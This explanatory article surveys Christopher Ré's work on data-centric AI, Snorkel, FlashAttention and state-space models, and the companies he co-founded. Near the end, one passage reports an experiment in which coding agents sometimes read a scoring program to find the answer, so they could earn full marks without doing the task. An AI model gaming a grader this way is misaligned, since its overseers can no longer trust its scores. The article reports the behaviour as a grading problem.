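# Christopher Ré on open foundation models and data-centric AI

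## Who is Christopher Ré, and what has he built?

Christopher Ré is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on databases, machine learning and the hardware that runs them. He leads a research group called Hazy Research and has co-founded several companies, including Snorkel AI, SambaNova and Together AI. He argues publicly that AI models are becoming commodities, meaning that many suppliers will offer much the same model and having one will give little advantage. In his view, the data behind an AI system will then set it apart from others. He also argues that foundation models will develop best if people build them in the open.

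A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. Large language models are the most familiar example. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but its developer may withhold the training data and code. Strictly speaking, an open-source model includes all three. Ré often uses "open source" for both kinds, but the difference matters to his case because people can run an open-weight model without being able to find out what went into it.

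He has made much of this case on the Hazy Research blog, in posts such as *AI's Linux Moment: An Open-Source AI Model Love Note* (January 2023). The tone is informal, and Ré jokes freely about himself. His Stanford biography says his closest friends think his best-known award was a mistake. The posts are therefore weaker evidence of his settled views than his papers are. Simran Arora, a member of the lab, co-wrote *What Data Centric AI is Not* (2021) and *Foundation Models are Entering their Data-Centric Era* (2022) with him.

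### Uncertain facts and fast machines

Ré came to databases through a guest lecture. In The Stanford Daily's *Q&A with Christopher Ré, MacArthur ‘Genius’* (2015), he recalled Jim Gray, a Turing Award winner, telling an undergraduate class that all the world's telescopes write their data to hard disks, so anyone who strapped the disks together would have a much bigger telescope. Ré came to think of scientific papers the same way, as knowledge in plain view that nobody can search properly.

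Ré earned his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2009 under Dan Suciu, according to the university's computer science department (UW CSE, 2015). They worked on probabilistic databases, which store the probability that each record is true instead of treating every record as true, as an ordinary database does. Answers to queries carry probabilities too. For example, if two papers each seem to report a certain fossil in a certain rock formation, the records drawn from them might have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 0.9. Simple multiplication fails when records depend on one another, or when one doubtful record feeds several steps of the same answer. An exact answer may then require going through every combination of true and false records. With n records there are 2ⁿ combinations, so researchers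 look for queries that can be answered exactly without checking them all, and for good approximations to the rest.

Ré applied this way of thinking to text in DeepDive, the system he became known for. He told The Stanford Daily that databases were made for financial transactions and every record in them is supposed to be correct, whereas people write documents that are vague and ambiguous. DeepDive reads such documents and fills a database with the facts it infers. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientist Christopher Ré named MacArthur fellow* gives the example of papers on fossils, where the system has to determine whether a passage refers to a given rock formation, whether that formation is the real site or another with the same name, and whether a species name means the creature or the rock. It considers both "yes" and "no" for each question and weighs how likely each answer is to lead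 to the final result. Ré said these choices run into the billions over millions of articles.

Users could steer DeepDive without knowing how to program. According to the MacArthur Foundation's 2015 profile *Christopher Ré*, they could improve its results by supplying simple rules from their own field and marking predictions right or wrong. Pharmacologists used it to collect relationships among genes, diseases and drugs, and a program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to search the dark web for human trafficking networks. The foundation said DeepDive was more accurate than human annotation, and Ré made a similar claim about human volunteers, but neither gave supporting figures. Ré said at the time that they were "not very close yet" to making such systems quicker to build and easier to use.

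Billions of choices also take a lot of computing. Processors that work in parallel on the same numbers normally check with each other before changing one, and Ré and his colleagues found that this checking took up much of the time. Their method, Hogwild!, skips the checks. Processors occasionally overwrite each other's work, but Stanford News reports that the calculation still came out right. This can work because training of this kind consists of many small corrections. If each correction changes only a few of the shared numbers, processors rarely overwrite each other, and later corrections repair the damage. Ré's group also used a theory from geometry to find a method for combining database tables that does no more computation than the worst case requires.

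In September 2015 the MacArthur Foundation gave Ré one of that year's 24 fellowships, worth $625,000 over five years, for this combination of theory and working software. By then he had already formed the two habits behind most of his later work. He uses probability to handle messy information, and he designs software around the hardware that runs it.

HoloClean applied the first habit to errors in tables. If nine records pair a postcode with Chicago and a tenth pairs it with "Cicago", the system weighs that pattern together with any rules and reference lists the user supplies, then picks the most likely repair. Snorkel, which began in the lab, uses many cheap, imperfect labels in place of labels made by hand. Papers based on this idea were still appearing in 2025. One of them, listed on *Chris Ré*, Snorkel AI's page about its co-founder, introduces Weaver, which combines several unreliable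 checkers of a language model's answers into a stronger one. The second habit led to FlashAttention, which speeds up a core operation of language models, and ThunderKittens, a toolkit for writing fast programs for AI chips. The lab's state-space models, which need no more memory for a long text than for a short one, are part of the same effort to make models cheaper to run.

Students did much of this work. Tri Dao led the work on FlashAttention, Albert Gu led the work on state-space models, and Alex Ratner led the work on Snorkel. Karan Goel, who wrote about state-space models with Gu, later founded the voice-AI company Cartesia with Gu, Ré and others. Ré writes on his Stanford homepage that the lab's "real goal" is to help students become professors, entrepreneurs and researchers, and that over a dozen members of the group have started professorships. He taught CS324, Stanford's course on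 large language models, with Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. His students ran the Stanford MLSys seminars, public talks on the systems side of machine learning, and now run the MLSys Podcast.

### What the companies sell

Ré founded Lattice Data, which grew directly out of DeepDive, with Michael Cafarella of the University of Michigan. Apple confirmed in May 2017 that it had bought the company. In *Apple Just Acquired This Little-Known Artificial Intelligence Startup*, Rao (2017) put the price between $175 million and $200 million, citing a single source. Apple also acquired Inductiv, the company built on HoloClean, in 2020.

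Ré keeps a public list of his interests at Stanford University. He names Cartesia, Engram, Rox, Snorkel, SambaNova and Together as companies he co-founded. He also owns a firm called Factory with friends and family, co-founded the venture firm Modern Capital, and advises GV, the venture arm of Google's parent Alphabet. The list includes several dozen more companies that he advised or invested in, or whose founders he helped early on. He does not state how much of any company he owns.

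Snorkel AI has the clearest stake in the claim that data distinguishes one AI system from another. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* that the company started in 2019 with software that automated much of data labeling. In 2025 it changed its business and began selling finished datasets. Many of these are now used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from an evaluation of each attempt. Snorkel also sells the scoring guides, or rubrics, that reviewers use to judge the attempts, and simulated environments for the model to work in. Ratner, the chief executive, put its revenue in September 2026 at an annual rate of $375 million.

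Ré's lab set out to replace slow human labeling, but Snorkel AI, the company that grew from it, relies on tens of thousands of human experts to write training tasks. Its success supports the view that AI developers will pay heavily for data. It gives much weaker support to the view that models are commodities, because Snorkel AI (2026) advertises itself as a "data factory" for frontier AI, and developers buy such data to make their models better than their competitors'.

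SambaNova makes chips for inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. It stands to gain if models are plentiful and customers compete on the cost of running them. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*, covers its July 2026 funding round. Shortly before that round closed, 董, in *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that Intel held about 9% of the company and was also a customer. The chief executive, Rodrigo Liang, says that SambaNova's chips run models faster than Nvidia's at a tenth of the power, though he has a commercial interest in that claim. The company now presents its chips as complements to Nvidia's as much as rivals, with Nvidia's chips processing the user's prompt and SambaNova's generating the answer.

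Together AI's business is closest to the other two claims. It rents out GPU clusters, charges customers for running open models, and has published the open training dataset RedPajama. Its *Together Link* lets programmers use the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 inside a coding agent they already have, which the company says cuts spending on models by more than half. In *The Open Source AI Stack*, the company advises customers to keep the layers of their software independent so that they can swap in a new open model in minutes. The company is using the commodity argument to sell its services, and the page uses "open source" and "open model" interchangeably.

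It can be hard to tell whether a project belongs to Ré's lab or to Together AI. Together AI's *ThunderKittens* introduces the toolkit of the same name as the company's own, while Ré's homepage lists it among the lab's projects.

It would be unfair to treat Ré's views as advertising, because some of his commitments are older than the businesses that now profit from them. The MacArthur Foundation was already praising his commitment to open-source code in 2015, and he was building databases from unreliable text before Snorkel AI existed. But all three claims now favor companies he helped found, so evidence from outside his lab and his companies deserves more weight.

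### The 2021 report on foundation models

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report written by more than a hundred people at Stanford, including Ré. It defines a foundation model as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The group rejected "language model" as too narrow and "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it. They added that they could not yet tell whether such models were a trustworthy foundation.

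The report is organized around two ideas, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behavior arises from training without anyone having designed it. The standard example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion. It could take on a new task from a description in the prompt, an ability that nobody had trained for or expected. Homogenization means that more and more applications rely on the same methods. Machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share a network design, and foundation models let them share the model itself. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT, which Google had released in 2018. An improvement or a flaw in one of these models could carry over to every system adapted from it. The combination of emergence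 and homogenization worried Bommasani and colleagues because a whole field might depend on something nobody fully understood.

Critics raised concerns about homogenization. *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) responded to the report's proposals for schools, which included feedback on open-ended writing. It warned that if a few models do this work everywhere, teaching methods, course content and assumptions about how people learn may converge, and existing inequities may become entrenched. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether the same individuals repeatedly lose out when separate systems share components, as when every employer's screening software rejects the same applicant. Sharing training data did appear to make this worse, and the paper also tested shared foundation models. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) quotes the report's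 own warning and objects that homogenization oversimplifies AI and locks in one way of building it.

The report had already conceded much of this, so the dispute is largely over whether caution is a sufficient answer. The idea supports Ré's first claim, that a model gives nobody an advantage if everyone starts from the same few. But everyone also inherits the same defects, and a thriving market in open models does not by itself fix that.

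The report also describes how academics were losing access. Deep learning had made it normal to publish code and datasets, and foundation models began to reverse this. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface, to a limited number of people, and did not release GPT-2's training data. Even where a company published a trained model, few researchers could afford to train one themselves. Smaller models were a partial substitute, since some abilities had appeared only at large scale. Bommasani and colleagues suggested public funding for computing, as with the Hubble Space Telescope, and networks of volunteers' machines. They still expected the gap between private and open models to stay large or grow, and the cost of entry to keep rising until even startups struggled. Ré's later talk of commodities suggests the opposite. He need not have contradicted himself, since the report notes that its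 authors do not all share all of its views.

Ré is listed last of six authors on the chapter about data. The other five, Laurel Orr, Simran Arora, Karan Goel, Avanika Narayan and Michael Zhang, have all written for his lab's blog. The six found that developers handled training data in a mostly ad hoc way, and proposed a "data hub", a set of tools for storing very large datasets, combining text with other kinds of data, tracking licenses and consent, and finding bad examples. They left open who would pay for the hub if an open-source community ran it, and who would be liable if someone broke a license. The hub would also help developers repair a model after release. The chapter cites earlier work in which Orr and colleagues corrected undesirable behavior in a deployed system by changing its data without changing the model.

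## Why does he say that progress comes from data more than from models?

From about 2016, members of Ré's lab, Hazy Research, gave talks arguing that models were becoming commodities and that training data would drive progress. In a 2021 retrospective, the lab wrote that most benchmark progress after 2017 came from better ways of feeding data to models. It estimated that these methods added about ten points of accuracy, while new models added a few tenths of a point. The methods included weak supervision, which trains models on many cheap, imperfect labels, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of examples, such as rotated photographs. Data-centric AI is the view that building, correcting and maintaining data is the main way to improve an AI system, and also the research on how to do it.

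The lab did not say which benchmarks it had in mind. Ré gave a more specific example in a talk that September, summarized in Snorkel AI's *Snorkel's Journey to Data-Centric AI, with Chris Ré* (2021). In a project with Stanford Medicine on classifying chest X-rays, switching between available models changed accuracy by only two or three points, and the quality and quantity of the labels mattered much more. Two or three points is still much more than a few tenths. Comparing off-the-shelf models also gives little evidence of what an entirely new kind of model might add.

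The other reason is that people who know the subject can help fix a system through its data. A radiologist who spots a mistake usually can't rewrite a neural network, but she knows the images and can supply rules or point to the cases that go wrong. According to Hazy Research's *What Data‑Centric AI is Not*, the lab also tried building such knowledge into models as constraints, but this rarely worked as well as putting it into the data. The post adds that statisticians have studied data for decades and understand neural networks much less well, so theoretical progress may be easier to make on data.

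In the same post, Ré and his co-author wrote that the choice is not "either-or" and that attention swings between models and data over time. They presented data-centric AI mainly as advice on where an engineer should spend her time. That advice is easier to defend than the ten-point figure, since it can be good even when models are improving quickly.

Data work did get less credit than model work. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test for image classifiers, came from forms that researchers at a US standards institute collected in the early 1990s. Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2023), in *DMLR*, counted fewer than 150 citations for the original publications, against 60,000 for a model paper that many people cite for the dataset. Others at Stanford were making a case similar to Ré's. Stanford HAI's *Data-Centric AI* (2022) describes DCBench, which James Zou and others released as a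 set of puzzles. One example is finding the smallest dataset that will train a given model.

### How Snorkel makes labels

Hand labeling is slow, and a change of plan can waste all of that work. If a team has labeled thousands of reviews "positive" or "negative" and then decides it needs "neutral", people have to read the reviews again. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, proposed that people write programs to produce the labels. The team can then change a program and run it again. The lab built a system called Snorkel around this idea.

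The user starts by writing labeling functions, short programs that each return a label for an example or no label at all. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of finding sentences in medical papers that report a chemical causing a disease. One function checks whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease comes first, and no label if the word is missing. Another function could look the pair up in a database of known effects. Each function can be wrong, and their labels often conflict.

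Snorkel then estimates how accurate each function is without seeing any true labels. It can do this from the functions' agreements and disagreements if their errors are independent. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for doing this with three functions at a time.

Suppose labelers A, B and C each vote +1 or −1, the two true labels are equally common, and the labelers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A labeler who is right with probability p gets a score a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right. A scores 0.8, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.4.

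Nobody can observe these scores directly, because that would take the true labels. But anyone can multiply two labelers' votes, which gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If their errors are independent, the average of this product equals the product of their scores:

- A and B: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- A and C: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- B and C: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

From these three averages, A's score is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same method gives the scores of B and C. The averages don't determine whether the scores are positive or negative, because three labelers who were always wrong would agree as often as three who were always right. The method therefore also depends on the assumption that the labelers are better than chance on average.

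Snorkel then uses the accuracies to combine the votes into a probability. Say A votes + and the other two vote −. If the true label is +, the chance of that pattern is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If the true label is −, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability of + is therefore 0.054 / 0.110, or about 0.49. A plain majority vote would choose − by two to one, even though the evidence is close to even.

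Finally, Snorkel trains an ordinary model on these probabilistic labels. A label of 0.98 pushes the model firmly toward +, while a label of 0.49 pushes it toward an undecided prediction. The trained model is useful because it can pick up patterns that the labeling functions miss. One of the medical sentences described a patient who developed the muscle disease myasthenia gravis after taking magnesium. All 33 labeling functions abstained, but the model correctly marked magnesium as the cause of the disease.

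All of this depends on knowing which errors are independent. Suppose B and C are copies of one rule that is right 70% of the time, while A is still right 90% of the time. B and C always agree, so their product averages 1, while A's product with each of them averages 0.32. The formula now gives B and C a score of √(0.32 × 1 / 0.32) = 1, or 100% accuracy, and A a score of √(0.32 × 0.32 / 1) = 0.32, or 66%. The copies get the higher score because they always agree with each other. Ratner and colleagues give a worse case, with five identical functions that do no better than a coin toss and five independent ones that are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent rates the identical functions at 100% and the others at 50%.

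Snorkel tries to prevent this by looking for functions whose votes are linked more closely than their accuracies explain, and it can check 100 functions on 10,000 examples in about 15 seconds. Users often write near-copies of the same rule. But agreement alone can't reveal a mistake that every function shares, so someone still has to look at real examples.

### Snorkel against hand labels

The 2017 paper describes a test of Snorkel with people outside the lab. Fifteen researchers came to a workshop, and 14 of them wrote labeling functions to find married couples in news articles. They had seven hours, including instruction and two and a half hours to write the functions. The comparison models were trained on about 2,500 labels from paid crowd workers, which is seven hours of work at ten seconds per label. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct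 with the share of all correct answers that it finds. The Snorkel users' models averaged 30.4, and the models trained on hand labels averaged 20.9. Eight users matched or beat the models trained on hand labels, and the best user scored 48.7.

This is good evidence that beginners can use the method, but all the participants could program in Python, six of the 14 did worse than hand labeling, and the study covers a single task.

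Ratner and colleagues also compared their Snorkel models with models trained on much larger hand-labeled sets, some of which had taken weeks or months to assemble. The table gives the results on a scale of 0 to 100. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Task | Measure | Snorkel | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that cause diseases | F1 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
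| Married couples in the news | F1 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal lung X-rays | AUC | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets about the weather | Accuracy | 65.6 | 68.8 |

On average, Snorkel came within 3.6% of hand labeling. For the X-rays, the labeling functions used only the radiologists' written reports, while the model learned from the images. Estimating the functions' accuracies also helped, since models trained on a simple average of the functions' votes did worse on all six tasks where the team tried it. The team still used a small set of true labels to choose the models' settings, which became important when critics later reexamined the method.

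### When a good average hides a failure

Labels can also be correct but too coarse. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro, Ré and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In hidden stratification, a single label covers several groups of cases that nobody has marked separately, and a model may do well on one group and badly on another.

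The clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on an X-ray. A model trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall. When a radiologist divided the positive cases by whether the patient had a drain, the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain. The overall AUC looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. But patients with drains are already being treated. The model did worse on patients without drains, who need a diagnosis most because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

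A radiologist found this shortcut by looking through the model's mistakes. A better average score would not have exposed it, and a new architecture trained on the same labels could easily learn it too. The team also tried sorting images automatically by how the model represented them. In one of the resulting groups, the model made many errors and 17% of cases had drains. In another, it made few errors and 84% had drains. The automatic method did not usefully separate the groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The problem has persisted, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses the common case where hospitals lack the records needed to define the groups.

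Two systems that Ré worked on make this kind of checking a routine part of engineering. *Robustness Gym* (2021) is a toolkit for testing language systems on chosen subgroups, altered inputs, special test sets and deliberate attacks. A sentiment analysis team that used it found performance drops of 18% or more.

*Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of the same name that Apple used in products that answer factual questions. Its engineers tagged important groups of queries, such as those about nutrition, and improved the labels in those groups without writing any model code. Overton cut errors by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9 compared with earlier production systems. Better data can't explain all of the improvement, because Overton also searched automatically for a good architecture and gave each tagged group some extra model capacity. On one group of rare, ambiguous queries,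 F1 rose by over 50 points with the same training data.

### From labels to prompts

Foundation models changed what users need data for, because a model could now attempt a task from a description, without a task-specific training set. In *Foundation Models are Entering their Data-Centric Era*, published in October 2022, Ré and Arora argued that once software such as PyTorch had made deep learning easy to use, success depended on how well a team described its own problem in data. They expected foundation models to spread and follow the same pattern, and predicted that smarter ways of collecting data would produce smaller and better models.

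Ré and Arora started from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of text it learns from. These formulas measure text in tokens, the small pieces a model divides it into. They thought this measure was crude because a model learns less from a thousand tokens of repeated boilerplate than from a thousand tokens of varied, informative text. They called this a hunch and offered no experiment to support it.

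*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) applies Snorkel's idea to prompts to make better use of small models. A small change of wording can change a language model's answer a great deal, so the method collects votes from several imperfect prompts. To check the claim "John went to the park" against a passage, the model first turns the claim into a question, such as "Did John go to the park?", and then answers it from the passage. Prompts with different example questions and styles produce three to six answers. Weak supervision estimates how reliable and how correlated these answers are, then combines them.

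With this method, the open model GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, matched or beat the published scores of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 15 of 20 benchmarks. The comparison favored GPT-J, because GPT-3's scores came from earlier papers that used ordinary prompts, and Arora and colleagues did not apply their method to GPT-3. Two of the 15 wins were by a tenth of a point. GPT-J also did much worse on tasks that depended on remembered facts, scoring 19.6 to GPT-3's 29.9 on a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Together Computer, now Together AI, supplied the computing.

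Much of the gain came from asking better questions. On one small reading benchmark, the new question format raised GPT-J's score from 25.0 to 83.3, and combining the votes added only 0.6. On another, however, combining the votes raised the score from 61.7 to 75.1. Questions probably work so well because they are common in the training data. In a sample of GPT-J's training text, open questions were about a thousand times more common than instructions to output "True or False".

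GPT-3 and GPT-J are now long out of date, but the approach has lasted in simpler forms. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) includes a version of it in its strategies for ordinary users, which is to ask the same thing in several ways and keep the most consistent answer.

### Where the argument is weakest

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but then a general method that uses more computing power overtakes those systems. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A labeling function is human knowledge written by hand, so the lesson applies to Snorkel even though the knowledge goes into the data rather than the model.

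Ré's own lab produced a good example. In *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?*, Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on cleaning tables, a task it had not been specially trained to do. With ten worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 filled in missing values correctly 88.4% of the time on a restaurant dataset and 98.5% of the time on a product dataset. HoloClean, the specialized system from Ré's lab, scored 33.1% and 16.2%. GPT-3 also matched or slightly beat HoloDetect, an error-finding tool built on weak supervision and data augmentation.

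However, GPT-3 was nearly useless at finding errors without the examples, scoring 6.9 and 0 out of 100 on the two datasets. On matching products between Walmart and Amazon, it scored 88.9 with ten hand-picked examples and 65.2 with random ones. These results fit Sutton's lesson, because a much bigger general model outperformed the specialized tools, and they also fit Ré's advice, because choosing the examples well added more than 20 points. They don't fit the claim that new models add only tenths of a point.

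Three years earlier, in the Overton paper, Ré and colleagues at Apple had suggested that weak supervision might remove the need for large pretrained models such as BERT on some workloads. By 2021, though, the field was mostly building on such models.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) criticized weak supervision more directly in *Weaker Than You Think*. They noticed that researchers who trained models on cheap, noisy labels usually kept a set of clean, hand-checked labels for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. On eight language datasets, simply training on those clean labels beat the weak supervision methods in almost every case. Without any clean labels, the weak supervision methods did about as well as the noisy labels they had learned from, or worse.

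Very few clean labels were enough. Weak supervision did better when there were fewer than about five per class, but with more than ten per class, training directly on the clean labels was better on most of the datasets. For a yes-or-no question, ten per class means 20 labels, which a person can write in a few minutes. The hardest task, finding 18 kinds of names and other terms in text, needed 400 cleanly labeled sentences, 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled ones.

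This is a serious problem for the method as a way to save labor, though it does not overturn the 2017 results. Zhu and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a model that had already learned a lot about language from unlabeled text, while Snorkel's text experiments used an older kind of network. They also took the weak labels as given and mostly tested ways of training on them, so their study is weaker evidence about how well Snorkel combines votes. Better pretrained models seem to need far fewer labels, so progress in models (and in the data behind them) has made a data technique less necessary.

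Language models can now also do much of the labeling. Ré and Arora expected this in 2022, when they suggested using several prompts or foundation models as noisy labelers and training a small specialist model on their combined output. *DALL* (2026) combines data programming with language models and active learning, in which the system picks the examples most worth labeling. The method for combining votes still applies when the labelers are language models, but correlated errors are still a danger because models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

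The best evidence for Ré's view today comes from work on choosing training data for large models. *Data-Centric AI in the Age of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes DataComp, a contest that fixes the training code and computing budget and lets people change only the dataset. This is close to a direct test of his view. Better filtering alone produced models that clearly beat OpenAI's original CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Some studies also found that removing poor examples improved models faster than the usual scaling laws predict. But Xu and colleagues say that researchers still don't know what makes a training set good. Training a large model costs too much to repeat for every candidate dataset, and the leading developers keep their datasets secret. Oala and colleagues, some of whom worked at Snorkel AI and Together, attribute the secrecy to the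 value of the data.

The more recent evidence is largely commercial. Developers pay for Snorkel AI's expert-written datasets, which they probably wouldn't do if computing power were all they needed. The company has also moved away from labeling software, which suggests that difficult tasks with reliable grading are now scarcer than the cheap labels Snorkel was built to produce.

Reliable grading is hard to get. In an experiment that Snorkel AI published in November 2026, a coding agent had to update a data file without being told which one. It could ask a simulated user, or it could open the scoring program in its workspace, which named the file. Agents sometimes opened the program. An agent that trains on such a task can earn full marks by reading the scoring program, much as the X-ray model earned a good score by finding the drain.

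## Can efficient methods put capable AI within more people's reach?

In *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?* (2023), Ré asked whether foundation models depend on one particular recipe or whether many recipes would work. If only one works and it is expensive, few organizations will be able to build such models, but if many work, some may be much cheaper. His first piece of evidence was that different groups kept getting similar results. Some led, but the others caught up fairly quickly, and open-source developers copied and improved the models.

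This is good evidence that the recipe is easy to learn. It's weaker evidence that people can afford to use it, since a group can know how to train a leading model and still lack the chips. Much of the lab's research is about that cost. The parallel training method Hogwild! (2011) was an early case of fitting an algorithm to the hardware. The lab later worked on low-precision training, which stores numbers in fewer bits so that a chip moves less data and calculates faster, but introduces small rounding errors.

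### FlashAttention

A transformer, the standard language-model design, uses an operation called attention to compare each token of a text with the others. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

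The scores form a table with a row and a column for every token. At 8,192 tokens, the table for a single attention head has about 67 million entries and takes up about 134 MB in 16-bit numbers. A model has many heads in each layer.

A table this size is slow to use because it doesn't fit in a GPU's fast on-chip memory. NVIDIA's A100 has 40 to 80 GB of main memory and about 20 MB of on-chip memory, which is split among 108 processors and is about ten times as fast (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *FlashAttention*). The standard method therefore writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to compute the average. The processors spend much of their time waiting for these transfers.

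FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory and never writes out the whole table. Softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a total over the whole row, while the chip processes only one block at a time. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running total and corrects the average with each block.

For example, suppose a row has four scores. Softmax first raises the number e to the power of each score, and say this gives 1, 3, 4 and 2. The matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Computed all at once, the output is:

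(1 × 10 + 3 × 20 + 4 × 30 + 2 × 40) / (1 + 3 + 4 + 2) = 270 / 10 = 27

Now take two blocks of two. The first has a total of 4 and an average of 70 / 4 = 17.5. The second has a total of 6 and an average of 200 / 6, or about 33.3. Weighting the two averages by their totals gives (4 × 17.5 + 6 × 33.3) / 10 = 27 again. The chip only has to remember the total and the average so far. (It also keeps the largest score so far and subtracts it from the others, because the exponentials could otherwise become too large to store.)

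The result is exact, apart from rounding, because the method still makes every comparison. Many earlier methods approximated attention to save arithmetic, but they were often no faster in practice because arithmetic wasn't the main delay. FlashAttention does more arithmetic than the standard method, since during training it recalculates parts of the table instead of storing them. In a test on a GPT-2 model with 1,024 tokens, it did 13% more arithmetic but moved 4.4 GB to and from main memory, compared with 40.3 GB for the standard method. The time fell from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3.

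The speedup was smaller for whole models, because attention is only part of the computation. Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large 15% faster than the existing speed record and GPT-2 up to three times as fast as common implementations.

Dao and five co-authors, not including Ré, published FlashAttention-4 in March 2026 for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. These chips multiply matrices twice as fast as the previous generation, but their speed at computing exponentials has grown less, so softmax became the bottleneck. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4 approximates the exponentials with polynomials and skips some corrections to the running average. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a variant that was 7.3% faster on average. FlashAttention isn't always the fastest.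 In the Blackwell tests in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), NVIDIA's cuDNN library was the fastest existing code in 92 of 124 cases.

None of these versions changes the number of comparisons. Doubling the length of a text still quadruples them.

### Models without attention

Ré also asked whether a model needs attention at all. The lab's main alternative was the state-space model, which carries a fixed-size summary of what it has read:

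x_k = A x_(k−1) + B u_k

y_k = C x_k

Here u_k is the input at step k, x_k is the summary, or state, and y_k is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B and C. In a tiny example with A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 1, the inputs 4, 2 and 6 give the states 4, 4 and 8. The model needs only the latest state to continue, so its memory use stays constant however long the text is. A transformer must store a key and a value for every earlier token.

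Stepping through a text one token at a time would make training very slow, but each output can also be computed directly from the inputs. In the example, the third output is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 8. Because A, B and C never change, the same weights (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) apply at every position. Sliding a fixed set of weights along a sequence is called a convolution, and a GPU can compute all its outputs in parallel. Developers can therefore train the model as a convolution and run it step by step.

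Replacing a random A with one designed to preserve a sequence's history raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time. That design was too slow and used too much memory for general use. In *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), Gu, Goel and Ré found a way to compute it up to 30 times faster with 400 times less memory. Their model, S4, was the first to solve Path-X, a test in which a model reads an image as 16,384 separate pixels and decides whether a path connects two points. S4 scored 88%, while all earlier models had done no better than guessing.

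Language was harder for S4, which generated text 60 times faster than a standard transformer but had a perplexity 0.8 points worse. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. H3, introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), added multiplications that let the model compare tokens. It came within 0.4 points of a transformer, and a version that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by one point. Hyena (2023) used no attention and matched small transformers with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Ré took Hyena as a sign that another path to capable AI exists. The lab's Monarch matrices also reduce computation by replacing a model's large weight matrices with products of sparser ones.

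The lab then found a weakness in its own alternative to attention. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models and found that attention-free designs trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Differences in recall accounted for 82% of the gap, where recall means retrieving details from earlier in the text, such as a person's surname when their first name is repeated. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled such details better than an attention-free one with 1.4 billion.

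Better training can't fully solve this, because a fixed-size state holds a fixed number of bits. If a text lists enough phone numbers, the state can't store them all. *Based* (2024), also from the lab, combines a fixed-size summary with exact attention over a short window of recent tokens, and lets developers choose how much memory to use for recall. It generated text up to 24 times faster than FlashAttention-2 at 1.3 billion parameters, but recall improved only as the memory grew.

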